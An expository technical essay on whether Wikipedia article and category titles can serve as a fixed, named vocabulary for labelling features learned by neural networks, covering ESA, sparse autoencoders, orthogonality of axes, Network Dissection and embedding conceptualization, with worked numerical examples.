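# Encyclopedia titles as fixed axes for naming neural network features, and whether the axes must be orthogonal

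## Learned features, named axes and what orthogonality means

Explicit semantic analysis (ESA) represents a text as a list of weights, one for each article in an encyclopedia. Gabrilovich and Markovitch built it on Wikipedia in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2009). Given the headline "Bernanke takes charge", their program picked out the articles Ben Bernanke, Federal Reserve, Monetarism and Inflation, among others, although the headline shares only one word with those titles. A person can read the list directly because each weight corresponds to an article with a title.

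Neural networks also turn text into lists of numbers, but those numbers have no titles. Researchers can find patterns in them that respond to particular things in the input, and must then name each pattern. An encyclopedia has a long list of names that people recognise, each with a text that defines what it covers. It could therefore serve as a titled dictionary, a fixed list of concepts for naming, and perhaps checking, what a network has learned. One objection is that encyclopedia articles overlap, as Inflation and Monetarism do in both words and subject matter. People usually picture axes at right angles, and it isn't obvious that axes at smaller angles to one another can serve as a standard.

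### Vectors, neurons and directions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which a series of layers transforms. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a layer as x ↦ σ(Wx + b), meaning that the layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function σ to every entry of the result. The entries of W and b are the network's weights (unrelated to the weights in an ESA list), and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. The space of all possible output vectors, with one dimension per neuron, is activation space. A transformer, the design behind current language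 models, also keeps a running total for each token called the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as the sum of the outputs of all components so far.

A learned feature is a neuron or a direction inside a trained network that responds to some property of the input. To say how much of a direction an activation contains, one needs the inner product. For two vectors u and v with n entries each it is

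u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The length of u is the square root of u · u. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have inner product 24 and length 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have inner product zero, so they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Cosines range from −1 to 1 in general, but from 0 to 1 between vectors with no negative entries, such as ESA's.

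Early work on language models tried to interpret each neuron as standing for one thing. But according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), many neurons respond to several unrelated inputs. One fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal.

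Levine illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane, each 72 degrees from its neighbours. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions. The inner product of that sum with direction 1 would ideally be 1, but it is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. A plane also has little room for nearly orthogonal directions, whereas in n dimensions the number of directions that fit with every pairwise cosine below a small fixed bound grows exponentially with n.

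### Sparse autoencoders, and why their features have no names

Levine cites classical compressed sensing theorems showing that someone who already knew the feature directions could often recover the features' strengths exactly from an activation. The theorems require that few features be active at once and that the directions nearly preserve the length of any combination of a few features, but they don't require the directions to be orthogonal. Anyone with a trained network's weights can record its activations, but the feature directions aren't listed anywhere. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding both the directions and the strengths from activations alone.

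A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Shu and colleagues give the standard form. An encoder takes an activation z with d entries and computes

h = ReLU(z W_enc + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result h has m entries, with m much larger than d. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ẑ = h W_dec + b_dec. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of h is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training minimises

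‖z − ẑ‖² + α ‖h‖₁

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The other term, α times the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of those strengths to zero. Without this term, the autoencoder could rebuild activations well without separating them into distinct features. Increasing α leaves fewer features active for each token but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate.

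A trained sparse autoencoder is a numbered list of directions, which are named later, usually by another language model. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this model writes a description of each feature based partly on the token sequences that activate it most strongly. For example, feature 7827 in layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B was labelled "references to specific tech products and their features". Some features track a word's form rather than a topic. In one passage, four features were active on the word "growing", and the two strongest tracked its "-ing" form. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), trained researchers still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and similar tools.

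Levine asks whether a sparse autoencoder recovers features that the network uses, or only imposes a new coordinate system that makes activations easier to describe. Classical theorems guarantee a unique dictionary when the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Features in a real network tend to occur together, which breaks the second condition. Some features may also not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes they are for the sake of its theory, but notes recent evidence of more complicated shapes.

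Researchers have become interested in single neurons again. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that handles subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They left about 200 neurons running and held the rest at their average values, and the model's preference for the right verb stayed nearly intact. Using sparse autoencoder features did not produce a smaller set. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in the model studied have either one role or one role that far outweighs the others. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of decomposing whole networks into readable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

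This makes less difference to naming than one might expect, because neurons also come with numbers instead of names. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron, L28 n2760, that raises the probability of the token "John" in two unrelated cases, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

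### How ESA builds axes that have names

Gabrilovich and Markovitch begin with the names instead. They motivate their method, ESA, with the word "cat", which one can either define as a mammal with four legs and so on, or describe by how strongly it is associated with concepts one already has. "Cat" is strongly associated with "feline" and "pet", and somewhat less with "mouse" and "Tom & Jerry". ESA uses the second approach. It assumes a list of basic concepts C₁, …, Cₙ and represents any text by n weights, each measuring how strongly the text is associated with one of the concepts.

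They set four requirements for the list. It should cover a large variety of topics. Someone should maintain it constantly, so that new concepts enter promptly. The concepts should be natural, meaning that people recognise and use them. Each concept also needs an associated text, which the program uses to work out the association between the concept and a word. Wikipedia meets all four requirements, with each article serving as one concept. A set of documents used in this way is called an index collection, and each document supplies one concept axis.

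The construction starts from a table T with a row for every word and a column for every article. The entry for word i and article j is

T[i, j] = tf(i, j) × log(n / df(i))

Here tf(i, j) is 1 + log(count) if the word occurs count times in the article, and zero if it does not occur. The logarithm keeps a word used a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much as a word used once. The term df(i) is the number of articles, out of n, that contain the word. A word found in every article has a multiplier of log 1 = 0, so it contributes nothing, while a rare word has a high multiplier. This scheme is called tf-idf, for term frequency times inverse document frequency.

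Gabrilovich and Markovitch then normalise the entries to cancel differences in article length. They write that they normalise each row, but their formula divides each entry by the square root of a sum of squares over all the terms, which normalises each column. Normalising columns fits the stated purpose, since each column is an article.

A small example of the table has three articles, Mouse (rodent), Mouse (computing) and Window screen, and four words. The counts are invented and the logarithms are base 10. "Mouse" and "screen" each occur in two of the three articles, so their multiplier is log(3/2), or 0.176. "Fur" and "mesh" each occur in one and have a multiplier of log 3, or 0.477. Each cell below gives the count and then the weight after normalising the columns.

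| Word | Mouse (rodent) | Mouse (computing) | Window screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 10 → 0.59 | 10 → 0.89 | 0 → 0 |
| screen | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.45 | 10 → 0.59 |
| fur | 1 → 0.80 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| mesh | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.80 |

In the rodent column, "mouse" has tf = 1 + log 10 = 2, so its raw weight is 2 × 0.176 = 0.352. "Fur" has tf = 1 and a raw weight of 0.477. The column's length is √(0.352² + 0.477²) = 0.593, and dividing each raw weight by this length gives 0.59 for "mouse" and 0.80 for "fur".

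One can read such a table in two directions. *Introducing Inter-Relatedness between Wikipedia Articles in Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2020) describes both, using a table of the same size with the words "information", "retrieval", "search" and "engines". Each article is a vector with four dimensions, one per word, and each word is a vector with three dimensions, one per article. ESA represents a word's meaning by its row, so "mouse" is (0.59, 0.89, 0) and "screen" is (0, 0.45, 0.59).

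For a longer text, ESA takes the centroid, or average, of the rows for its words. Gabrilovich and Markovitch illustrate this with the sentence "I purchased a mouse and a screen". Both nouns are ambiguous. "Mouse" has strong weights on the animal and the device, and "screen" has strong weights on window screens and computer screens. In the small table, "screen" by itself points most strongly to Window screen. But the average of the two rows is (0.30, 0.67, 0.30), which puts Mouse (computing) well ahead because it is the only article to which both words contribute. The tiny vocabulary adds somewhat to this lead, since it contains no rare word specific to that article that would take up part of its column. The program has no step that identifies word senses. The separation results from adding the rows, and Gabrilovich and Markovitch claim only that it is partial.

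The real table is much larger. They started from the Wikipedia of 11 November 2005, which held 910,989 articles. They removed articles with fewer than 100 words, not counting stop words such as "the" and "of", and articles with fewer than five incoming and outgoing links. They also removed articles about specific dates, disambiguation pages and category pages. This left 171,332 concepts, just under a fifth of the encyclopedia. From the text they removed stop words and any word that occurred in fewer than three articles, and reduced the others to their stems, which left 296,157 distinct terms. A snapshot from March 2006 gave 241,393 concepts by the same rules, so the set of axes had grown by about 40 percent in four months.

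They also pruned the rows, because a common word occurs in many articles that have little to do with it. The program sorted each word's articles by weight and cut the list where the weights levelled off. This reduced the list for the stem "link" from 106,988 articles to 838. The pruning affected only 4,866 terms and left most words unchanged.

The ranked titles are easy to interpret. In *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis*, Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich analyzed a short news item about astronomers who had photographed what seemed to be a planet orbiting another star. The article "Extrasolar planet" ranked fourth, although the item did not contain that phrase. For the headline "New Jaguar model unveiled by firm", the top ten titles were all about cars rather than the animal.

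Egozi and colleagues call such concepts explicit, as opposed to the implicit concepts of older methods. The main older method is latent semantic analysis, which applies singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation, to a table of words and documents and keeps the most prominent dimensions. The resulting axes are always orthogonal but have no titles, whereas ESA's axes all have titles and nothing in its construction makes them orthogonal. A sparse autoencoder's directions have no titles and are not orthogonal.

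### Three things called orthogonality

People arguing over whether ESA's axes must be orthogonal can easily confuse a habit of calculation, a property of vectors and a relation between subjects. The small table is enough to show how the three differ.

ESA compares two texts by taking the cosine of their weight lists. The calculation multiplies the two texts' weights on Mouse (rodent), does the same for Mouse (computing), and adds up the products. It never multiplies a weight on one title by a weight on another. If one text had weight only on Mouse (rodent) and a second only on Mouse (computing), their cosine would be zero whatever the two articles contained. In this sense the coordinates are always perpendicular, because choosing this calculation means treating them that way.

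Whether the concept vectors really are perpendicular is a different matter, and one can check it by taking cosines between the columns. Mouse (rodent) and Window screen share no word, so their cosine is 0. Mouse (rodent) and Mouse (computing) have cosine 0.53, and Mouse (computing) and Window screen 0.27. The habit and the property meet in one formula. Suppose that a text stands for a weighted sum of concept vectors c₁, …, cₙ, with weights uᵢ for one text and vᵢ for another. The inner product of the two sums is

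Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ (cᵢ · cⱼ)

If the concept vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, every term with i different from j vanishes, leaving Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ, which ESA's ordinary cosine uses. If the vectors are not perpendicular, these cross terms can be nonzero, but the ordinary cosine still omits them. Only experiments can show how much this omission matters for a given task.

ESA's pruning rules also mean that its concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Every remaining term occurs in at least three articles, so an article normally shares each of its terms with at least two other articles. Placing encyclopedia concepts inside a network adds a stricter limit, because a space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular vectors. An activation space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, could hold at most 4,096 of the 171,332 concepts at right angles to one another.

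*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, measures how far a set of features is from orthogonal. It takes each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averages these values over all features, so a score of zero means that every pair is orthogonal. The three toy articles score 0.44. Two random directions in a large space are usually much closer to orthogonal than that. The typical size of their cosine is about one over the square root of the dimension, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. But encyclopedia articles are not random directions, and those on neighbouring topics should lie much closer together.

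The cosine between two columns is not a reliable measure of whether their subjects overlap. Rodents and computer accessories have almost nothing to do with each other, yet their columns have a cosine of 0.53, entirely because of one shared word. Conversely, two articles about the same illness, one in clinical language and the other in everyday language, might share few words and have nearly perpendicular columns. One subject can also contain another. Of the ten titles that Egozi and colleagues list for the Jaguar headline, six are the Jaguar marque or one of its models. Anything true of the XJ is in some sense part of the subject of Jaguar (car).

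Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the inner product, and the sum of products given earlier is only the simplest choice. Levine describes work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who ask whether activation space has an inner product under which concepts that vary independently are orthogonal. They estimate it from the model's last matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token. If such an inner product exists, two directions that are oblique under the ordinary formula may be perpendicular under the new one, and a table of cosines between features would change too.

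Gabrilovich and Markovitch set four requirements for basic concepts, and independence of the axes is not one of them. They mention it later, to explain why axes taken from the Open Directory Project, a web directory arranged as a hierarchy, matched human judgements of relatedness less well than Wikipedia's did. The axes should ideally be "as independent as possible", they write, and a hierarchy violates this. They give no test of independence that a set of articles must pass, and they do not distinguish independent subjects from perpendicular vectors.

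Comparing encyclopedia titles with learned features raises the questions of what fixed names offer that labels written afterwards do not, and how much overlap between the axes matters. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (2022) has tried fixed names on the vectors of language models, re-expressing a text's vector as a list of its cosines with named concepts. The effect of overlap may well depend on the task. In scoring how alike two texts are, errors can average out over thousands of axes, but in naming a single feature, two neighbouring titles may both fit the same direction.

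## The case for an encyclopedia as a fixed set of names

Two careful people who name a feature after looking at it might well choose different names. If the texts that activate it most strongly are all about prices in the 1970s, they could defend "inflation", "economic history", "central banks" or "the 1970s". With an encyclopedia, the names exist before anyone examines the model. The namer has to pick from titles that other people wrote for other reasons, and anyone who repeats the procedure on the same data gets the same answer.

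Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, object to the two usual alternatives to a large, fixed set of names. Picking a few concepts by hand assumes that the network uses the categories its examiners thought of, and it invites confirmation bias. Having a language model write the labels means explaining one black box with another. A very long list compiled without the network in mind, such as the titles in an encyclopedia, avoids both problems, provided it contains the right name.

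Each title also has an article that defines what the title covers. A label such as "bars" could mean counters for drinks or units of pressure. Wikipedia has separate articles for these, bar (counter) and bar (unit), and Hassan and Mihalcea (2009) use them as examples in *Cross-lingual Semantic Relatedness Using Encyclopedic Knowledge*. Someone who doubts that a title fits a feature can compare the article with the texts that activate the feature.

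Fixed names also make it possible to compare directions from different networks. The cosine between a direction in a network with 768 dimensions and one in a network with 4,096 is undefined because the vectors have different lengths. Even in networks of equal size, the twelfth entry of one vector doesn't correspond to the twelfth entry of the other. But if both directions can be described by scores on the same encyclopedia titles, each becomes a list with one entry per title, and the lists can be compared entry by entry. The same is true of directions from two layers of one model. Gabrilovich and Markovitch had a similar idea for texts when they called their basic concepts a "canonical n-dimensional semantic space".

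### Comparing languages through shared titles

ESA has already served this purpose for human languages. Interlanguage links connect Wikipedia articles on the same subject, such as Moon in English and Luna in Spanish. Hassan and Mihalcea built an ESA table for each of four Wikipedias (English, Spanish, Arabic and Romanian) as they stood in October 2008. To compare an English word with a Spanish one, their program looks up each word in its own language's table and keeps up to 10,000 of its highest-weighted concepts. It then uses the links to translate one list into the other language's titles, so neither word needs a dictionary entry. For each word, the program adds up the weights on the concepts where both words have some weight, and the relatedness score is the average of the two sums.

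They tested the method on translations of English word pairs that people had rated for relatedness. On the larger set, which had 353 pairs, the rank correlation between the program's scores and the human ratings was 0.71 within English. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.55 between English and Spanish, slightly higher than the 0.50 within Spanish. It was only 0.26 within Arabic and 0.28 within Romanian, which both had much smaller Wikipedias, and 0.20 between the two.

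Shared titles therefore carried meaning from one language to another, but with a loss that varied with the encyclopedias. One likely cause is incomplete linking. About 58 percent of Spanish articles linked to an English one, but only 14 percent of English articles linked to a Spanish one. Some links ran in only one direction, and Hassan and Mihalcea had to add the reverse links. Linked articles also often gave a concept different weights because different people had written them.

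Two English-language models should be easier to compare than two languages, because a single Wikipedia can supply the axes for both models. The comparison then doesn't depend on links between language editions, which can be missing, and each title refers to the same article for both models. This is an inference from how the method works, since Hassan and Mihalcea studied words, not networks.

### Two ways to place a feature on titled axes

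A learned feature is not a text, so ESA cannot process it directly. One way round this, the activation route, is to describe the feature by the texts that excite it. Let t₁, …, t_k be those texts, let e(t) be the ESA vector of a text t, and let b be the average ESA vector of a large sample of ordinary texts. The feature's profile is

p = (e(t₁) + … + e(t_k)) / k − b

The titles with the highest entries in p are the candidate names. Subtracting the baseline b keeps some titles, which score well on almost any text, from appearing near the top of every feature's list.

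The table of three articles from the previous section shows this. Suppose a feature is most active on the texts "mouse fur" and "mouse". On the axes Mouse (rodent), Mouse (computing) and Window screen, their ESA vectors are (0.70, 0.45, 0) and (0.59, 0.89, 0), which average to (0.65, 0.67, 0). The feature would be named Mouse (computing), by a narrow margin. Now suppose the ordinary texts are "mouse", "screen" and "mouse screen". Their average is (0.30, 0.67, 0.30), and subtracting it leaves (0.35, 0.00, −0.30). The name becomes Mouse (rodent), because the feature's texts are no more about computer mice than ordinary texts are. The name therefore depends partly on which ordinary texts are chosen, so a fixed standard would have to fix those too.

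The other way, the direction route, works on the feature's direction d inside the network. One feeds each title to the model, records the vector vⱼ that the model produces for title j, and computes

sⱼ = cos(d, vⱼ)

The candidate names are the titles whose vectors have the highest cosines with d. The title vectors have to come from the same layer as d, or from a layer whose vectors we can convert to that layer's coordinates, because otherwise the cosine compares unrelated coordinates.

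The activation route takes the meaning of a title from an article that people wrote, using a table of word counts built without the network. The network only determines which texts are averaged. The direction route takes the meaning from the network itself, since vⱼ is the vector it computes for the words of the title. If that vector poorly matches the article's subject, the names will be wrong in the same way, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

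The activation route also has a weakness, because it can name a feature after the subject of the texts where it is active rather than after what it responds to. A feature that responds to abbreviations may be most active on hospital records, and would then receive medical titles. The direction route does not depend on a particular sample of texts, and it takes little compute because the model processes each title only once. Since the two routes fail for different reasons, a name that both produce deserves more confidence than a name from either alone.

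All of this follows from the definitions, not from experiments. No one seems to have published a test of the activation route with ESA vectors on a network's features. The closest experiments use image classifiers, with labelled pictures in place of articles.

### Fixed names for image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well single units of an image network match concepts that people recognise. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, and it produces a map of activations across the image. They merged several collections of annotated pictures into one dataset, called Broden. People had marked the objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours in these pictures, mostly pixel by pixel. Each label corresponds to an English word. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "black", "cat" and "leg".

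The method tests every unit against every concept. For each unit it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all locations in the dataset, and marks the regions above that level. It then compares those regions with the regions that people labelled with the concept:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

IoU stands for intersection over union, with both areas totalled over many images. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that passes for several concepts is labelled with the one that has the highest score. The number of different concepts with at least one detector summarises the whole layer.

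A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share just under 8 percent of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as unexplained, and adds that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit even so. A low threshold makes sense partly because a difference in size limits the score. If a unit's marked regions make up 0.5 percent of the pixels and a concept covers 5 percent, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Their aim was to rank networks, and they describe the score as "comparable across networks".

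Human raters gave the names moderate support. They accepted 71 percent of the automatic names as descriptive for interpretable units in the highest convolutional layer of the network AlexNet, compared with 91 percent for names that people had written. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, mainly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, warns that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the vocabulary.

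The best evidence for fixed names in this work is a rotation experiment. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units from a version of AlexNet that recognises places, and multiplied its output by a random rotation matrix, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, so the rotated network classifies images exactly as well as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations produced smaller losses. Interpretable concepts were therefore concentrated in the network's own units rather than present in every direction. The researchers had to count names in the same way before and after the rotation to find this out, which would have been hard if somebody had written new descriptions for each set of units.

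Later methods use longer lists. CLIP-Dissect starts from 20,000 common English words and uses CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, to work out which word best fits the images that activate a neuron. It needs no annotated images. Dalal and colleagues took their names from a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, so theirs is the published work closest to the activation route.

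They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers, and studied a layer of 64 neurons near its output. For each neuron, they collected one group of images that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum and another that activated it to 20 percent or less. People had labelled the objects in these images. The program matched each object to the class of the same name in the hierarchy, then searched for a class or combination of classes that separated the two groups. It scored each candidate by the share of all the images that it placed in the correct group.

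For neuron 1, the search returned "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues downloaded new pictures of crosswalks from Google Images, and 165 of 186 (88.7 percent) activated the neuron. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its new pictures activated the neuron. The Wikipedia hierarchy produced 19 different confirmed names, compared with 5 from CLIP-Dissect and 14 from GPT-4, which worked from lists of the objects in the images.

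This favours a long list of titles, but less than the figure of 2 million suggests. The program connected images to the hierarchy only through objects that people had labelled, so it could return only the names of those objects and the broader classes above them, a small part of the hierarchy. Some of its advantage over CLIP-Dissect may come from the human labels, which CLIP-Dissect did not use.

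The confirmed names were also far from exclusive. Neuron 1 was active on 28.9 percent of the pictures that Dalal and colleagues had downloaded for other names. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different image collection and network. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons, and a statistical test on separate images supported 29 of those. But each of the 32 neurons was active on 23 to 78 percent of the pictures for other names. The neuron named "fence" was active on 98.75 percent of the fence pictures and 77.85 percent of the others. Six neurons received the name "snowy_mountain".

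*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes attaching to each name the probability that it is true of an input when the neuron is active. If one picture in ten contained a crosswalk and the two rates above held, 8.9 percent of all pictures would contain a crosswalk and activate the crosswalk neuron, and another 26 percent would activate it without containing one. Only about a quarter of the pictures that activate the neuron would then contain a crosswalk.

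Researchers have had far fewer labelled concepts for text than for images. *Capsule Lens* (2026), a method for locating concepts in a model's activations, uses 1,000 visual concepts, with 100 images each, from a collection of pictures with labelled boxes. It uses only 43 labelled textual concepts, which come from SemCor, a body of text that people have annotated with word meanings. Wikipedia could supply many more names, and one group has tried applying its categories to the vectors of language models.

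### Wikipedia categories as axes for a language model

Shaul Markovitch, who created ESA with Gabrilovich, returned to the problem with Adi Simhi in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*. Their method follows the direction route. They start from a function f that turns a text into a vector with k entries, and a list of concepts c₁, …, cₙ. A second function τ gives a piece of text for each concept, which in most of their experiments is simply its title. Feeding these texts to the model gives one vector per concept,

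ĉᵢ = f(τ(cᵢ))

Any other vector l in the same space then has the conceptual description

CES(l) = (sim(l, ĉ₁), …, sim(l, ĉₙ))

where CES stands for Conceptualizing Embedding Spaces and sim is a measure of similarity, usually the cosine. If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine is just the inner product. One can then stack the concept vectors as the rows of a matrix M with n rows and k columns, and the whole description is a single multiplication, CES(l) = M l.

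One could apply the formula to any vector in the space, including a sparse autoencoder's feature directions, provided f gives vectors from the same layer. Simhi and Markovitch applied it to vectors of texts, so their results are only indirect evidence about features.

Simhi and Markovitch use Wikipedia's categories as their concepts, rather than its articles. Categories form a graph in which broad ones lead to narrower ones, and a category's depth is the length of the shortest path to it from the root. Depth 1 has 37 categories, including Mathematics and Health. Depth 2 has 706, including Public health, and depth 3 has 3,467. The links don't always mean "is a kind of", so Simhi and Markovitch scored each link by how many parents a category shares with its siblings, then dropped the lowest-scoring 35 percent of each category's links to its parents.

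The names change greatly with depth. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top categories with SRoBERTa at depth 1 were Mass media, People and Health. At depth 3 they were Viruses, Infectious diseases and Disease outbreaks, although Viral marketing came fifth, presumably because of the word "viral".

Going deeper in every category would make the list unmanageable, so they also grow a list selectively. The program starts with the 37 broadest categories and computes the average CES vector of some sample texts. It takes the category with the highest weight, adds its best-scoring subcategories, and repeats until the list reaches the desired size. For the virus sentence, a list grown from its source news article gave Viruses, Disease outbreaks and Virus taxonomy.

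The selective version loses some of the appeal of fixed names. The list now depends on the sample texts and on the model, because the model's vectors determine which category to expand. Two models would get different axes unless someone built the list once and used it for both.

Simhi and Markovitch tested whether the conceptual vectors keep the content of the originals by training two classifiers on each of seven collections of texts sorted by topic and measuring how often the two gave the same answer. One classifier used SRoBERTa's 768-entry vectors, and the other used CES vectors on a selectively grown list of 768 categories. They ran the test with random forests, which combine many small decision trees, and again with a method that classifies a text by its five nearest neighbours. Kappa is the forests' agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

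| Collection | Agreement, forests | Kappa, forests | Accuracy of forests, original / concepts | Agreement, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.61 | 0.58 | 68.0% / 56.4% | 0.82 |
| Yahoo | 0.63 | 0.59 | 61.5% / 57.9% | 0.75 |
| Ohsumed | 0.69 | 0.58 | 41.5% / 40.4% | 0.75 |
| DBpedia 14 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 88.4% / 87.0% | 0.93 |
| AG News | 0.87 | 0.83 | 85.7% / 84.9% | 0.92 |
| R8 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 79.8% / 79.9% | 0.92 |
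| BBC News | 0.96 | 0.95 | 97.0% / 95.8% | 0.98 |

Agreement was higher with nearest neighbours than with forests of decision trees in every collection. This is probably because each branch of a tree uses only one coordinate, so changing the axes changes the trees even when no information is lost, whereas the neighbour method uses the whole vector. The results hardly depended on details of the list. The forests' agreement changed by no more than 0.02 when each category was deleted after its subcategories were added, which removes one obvious source of overlap, or when a bare title was replaced with a phrase that also names two of its subcategories.

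High agreement is weaker evidence for the names than it looks. With 768 categories and 768 original dimensions, M is a square matrix. If its rows are linearly independent, one can recover the original vector exactly from the conceptual one, even if the titles are wrong. Simhi and Markovitch illustrate this by attaching a random English word to each original dimension. A classifier trained on the result agrees perfectly with the original, though the words don't describe the dimensions. They therefore also had people and other models guess a text's class from its top three concepts alone.

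### What three models make of "Manhattan Project"

Comparing models shows most clearly what shared titles can do. Simhi and Markovitch gave the text "Manhattan Project" to three models, SBERT, SRoBERTa and ST5, and described each resulting vector with the same 3,467 categories from depth 3.

| Model | Top three categories | Cosine with "Nuclear bomb" | Cosine with "New York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | City-states; New York City nightlife; Theatre by city | 0.49 | 0.74 |
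| SRoBERTa | Military projects; New York City nightlife; Space programs | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ST5 | Nuclear technology; Nuclear power; Nuclear energy | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The names suggest that SBERT's vector reflects the borough, ST5's the bomb, and SRoBERTa's some of each. As a check, Simhi and Markovitch computed the cosines in the last two columns directly in each model's original space, and these agree with the names. The models differed similarly on "FC Barcelona". SBERT's top categories were Government of Spain, Spanish people and Catalan culture, while the other two models' were about teams and sport. SBERT's vector was also closer to "politics in Spain" than to an American football team, while the other models' vectors were closer to the team.

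The check is not fully independent of the names, because it uses cosines between vectors from the same model, but it does show that the categories summarise something present in the vectors. The difference between the three models would have been hard to see from their raw coordinates, which have nothing in common.

Shared titles let one compare the order of the names across models, but they don't put the cosines on a common scale. ST5's vector for "Manhattan Project" has a cosine of 0.79 with "New York", higher than SBERT's 0.74, even though New York dominates SBERT's list and not ST5's. ST5 evidently gives high cosines to many pairs of texts.

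SBERT's result also shows a risk of the direction route. If "Manhattan Project" had been one of the titles, its vector would have been closer to New York than to nuclear weapons, and an SBERT feature that responds to New York might have been named "Manhattan Project". The activation route would avoid this particular mistake because the article on the Manhattan Project is full of words like "uranium", however SBERT represents its title.

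Simhi and Markovitch used the same categories to follow the word "Government" through the layers of BERT and GPT-2, averaging the token vectors at each layer. In one of the two models, the categories Transport, Medicine and Corruption rose from low ranks to the top. The shared axes make this shift visible, but the experiment doesn't show whether it reflects how the model processes the word or results from averaging tokens and comparing them with short titles.

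### Better vectors for the titles

Much depends, then, on how one gets from a title to a vector. In 2019 Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke, in *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, proposed to do without title vectors and to learn each concept from its members. They worked with word2vec, which gives every word one fixed vector. Their names came from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a large database of statements such as "a chair is a piece of furniture", and not from an encyclopedia. For an instance i and a concept c, the score

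rep(i, c) = P(c | i) × P(i | c)

is high only when the instance suggests the concept and the concept also suggests the instance. "Chair" scores a few thousand times higher than "car" for furniture. After filtering, 637 concepts remained, each with at least 100 good instances. Schwarzenberg and colleagues then trained a small network to take in a word's vector and switch on the right concepts.

The trained network was more selective than cosines. For "listening", the 25 concepts with the highest cosines included "personality", "filling" and "great", all of which the network switched off. It could also switch on concepts whose own vectors lay far from the word's. But on held-out words it missed most of the correct concepts, with a recall of 0.16 and a precision of 0.43. Its F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.22. These figures are weighted averages over the 637 concepts.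 Sharply bounded concepts did best, with 0.81 for "province" and 0.76 for "choreographer", while "location", "legend" and "dish" scored zero. The task was hard because the data had 524 negative examples for every positive one.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues take the meaning of a name from outside the model, as the activation route does, but still work on vectors. Their method needs an extra trained network, which has errors of its own. When two models appear to differ, the cause might lie in the models or in the networks trained to read them. *SESA* (2017), short for supervised explicit semantic analysis, trains the neural encoder itself, together with a layer that projects its output onto named categories. The resulting model has readable axes by design, but the method does not help interpret a model that already exists.

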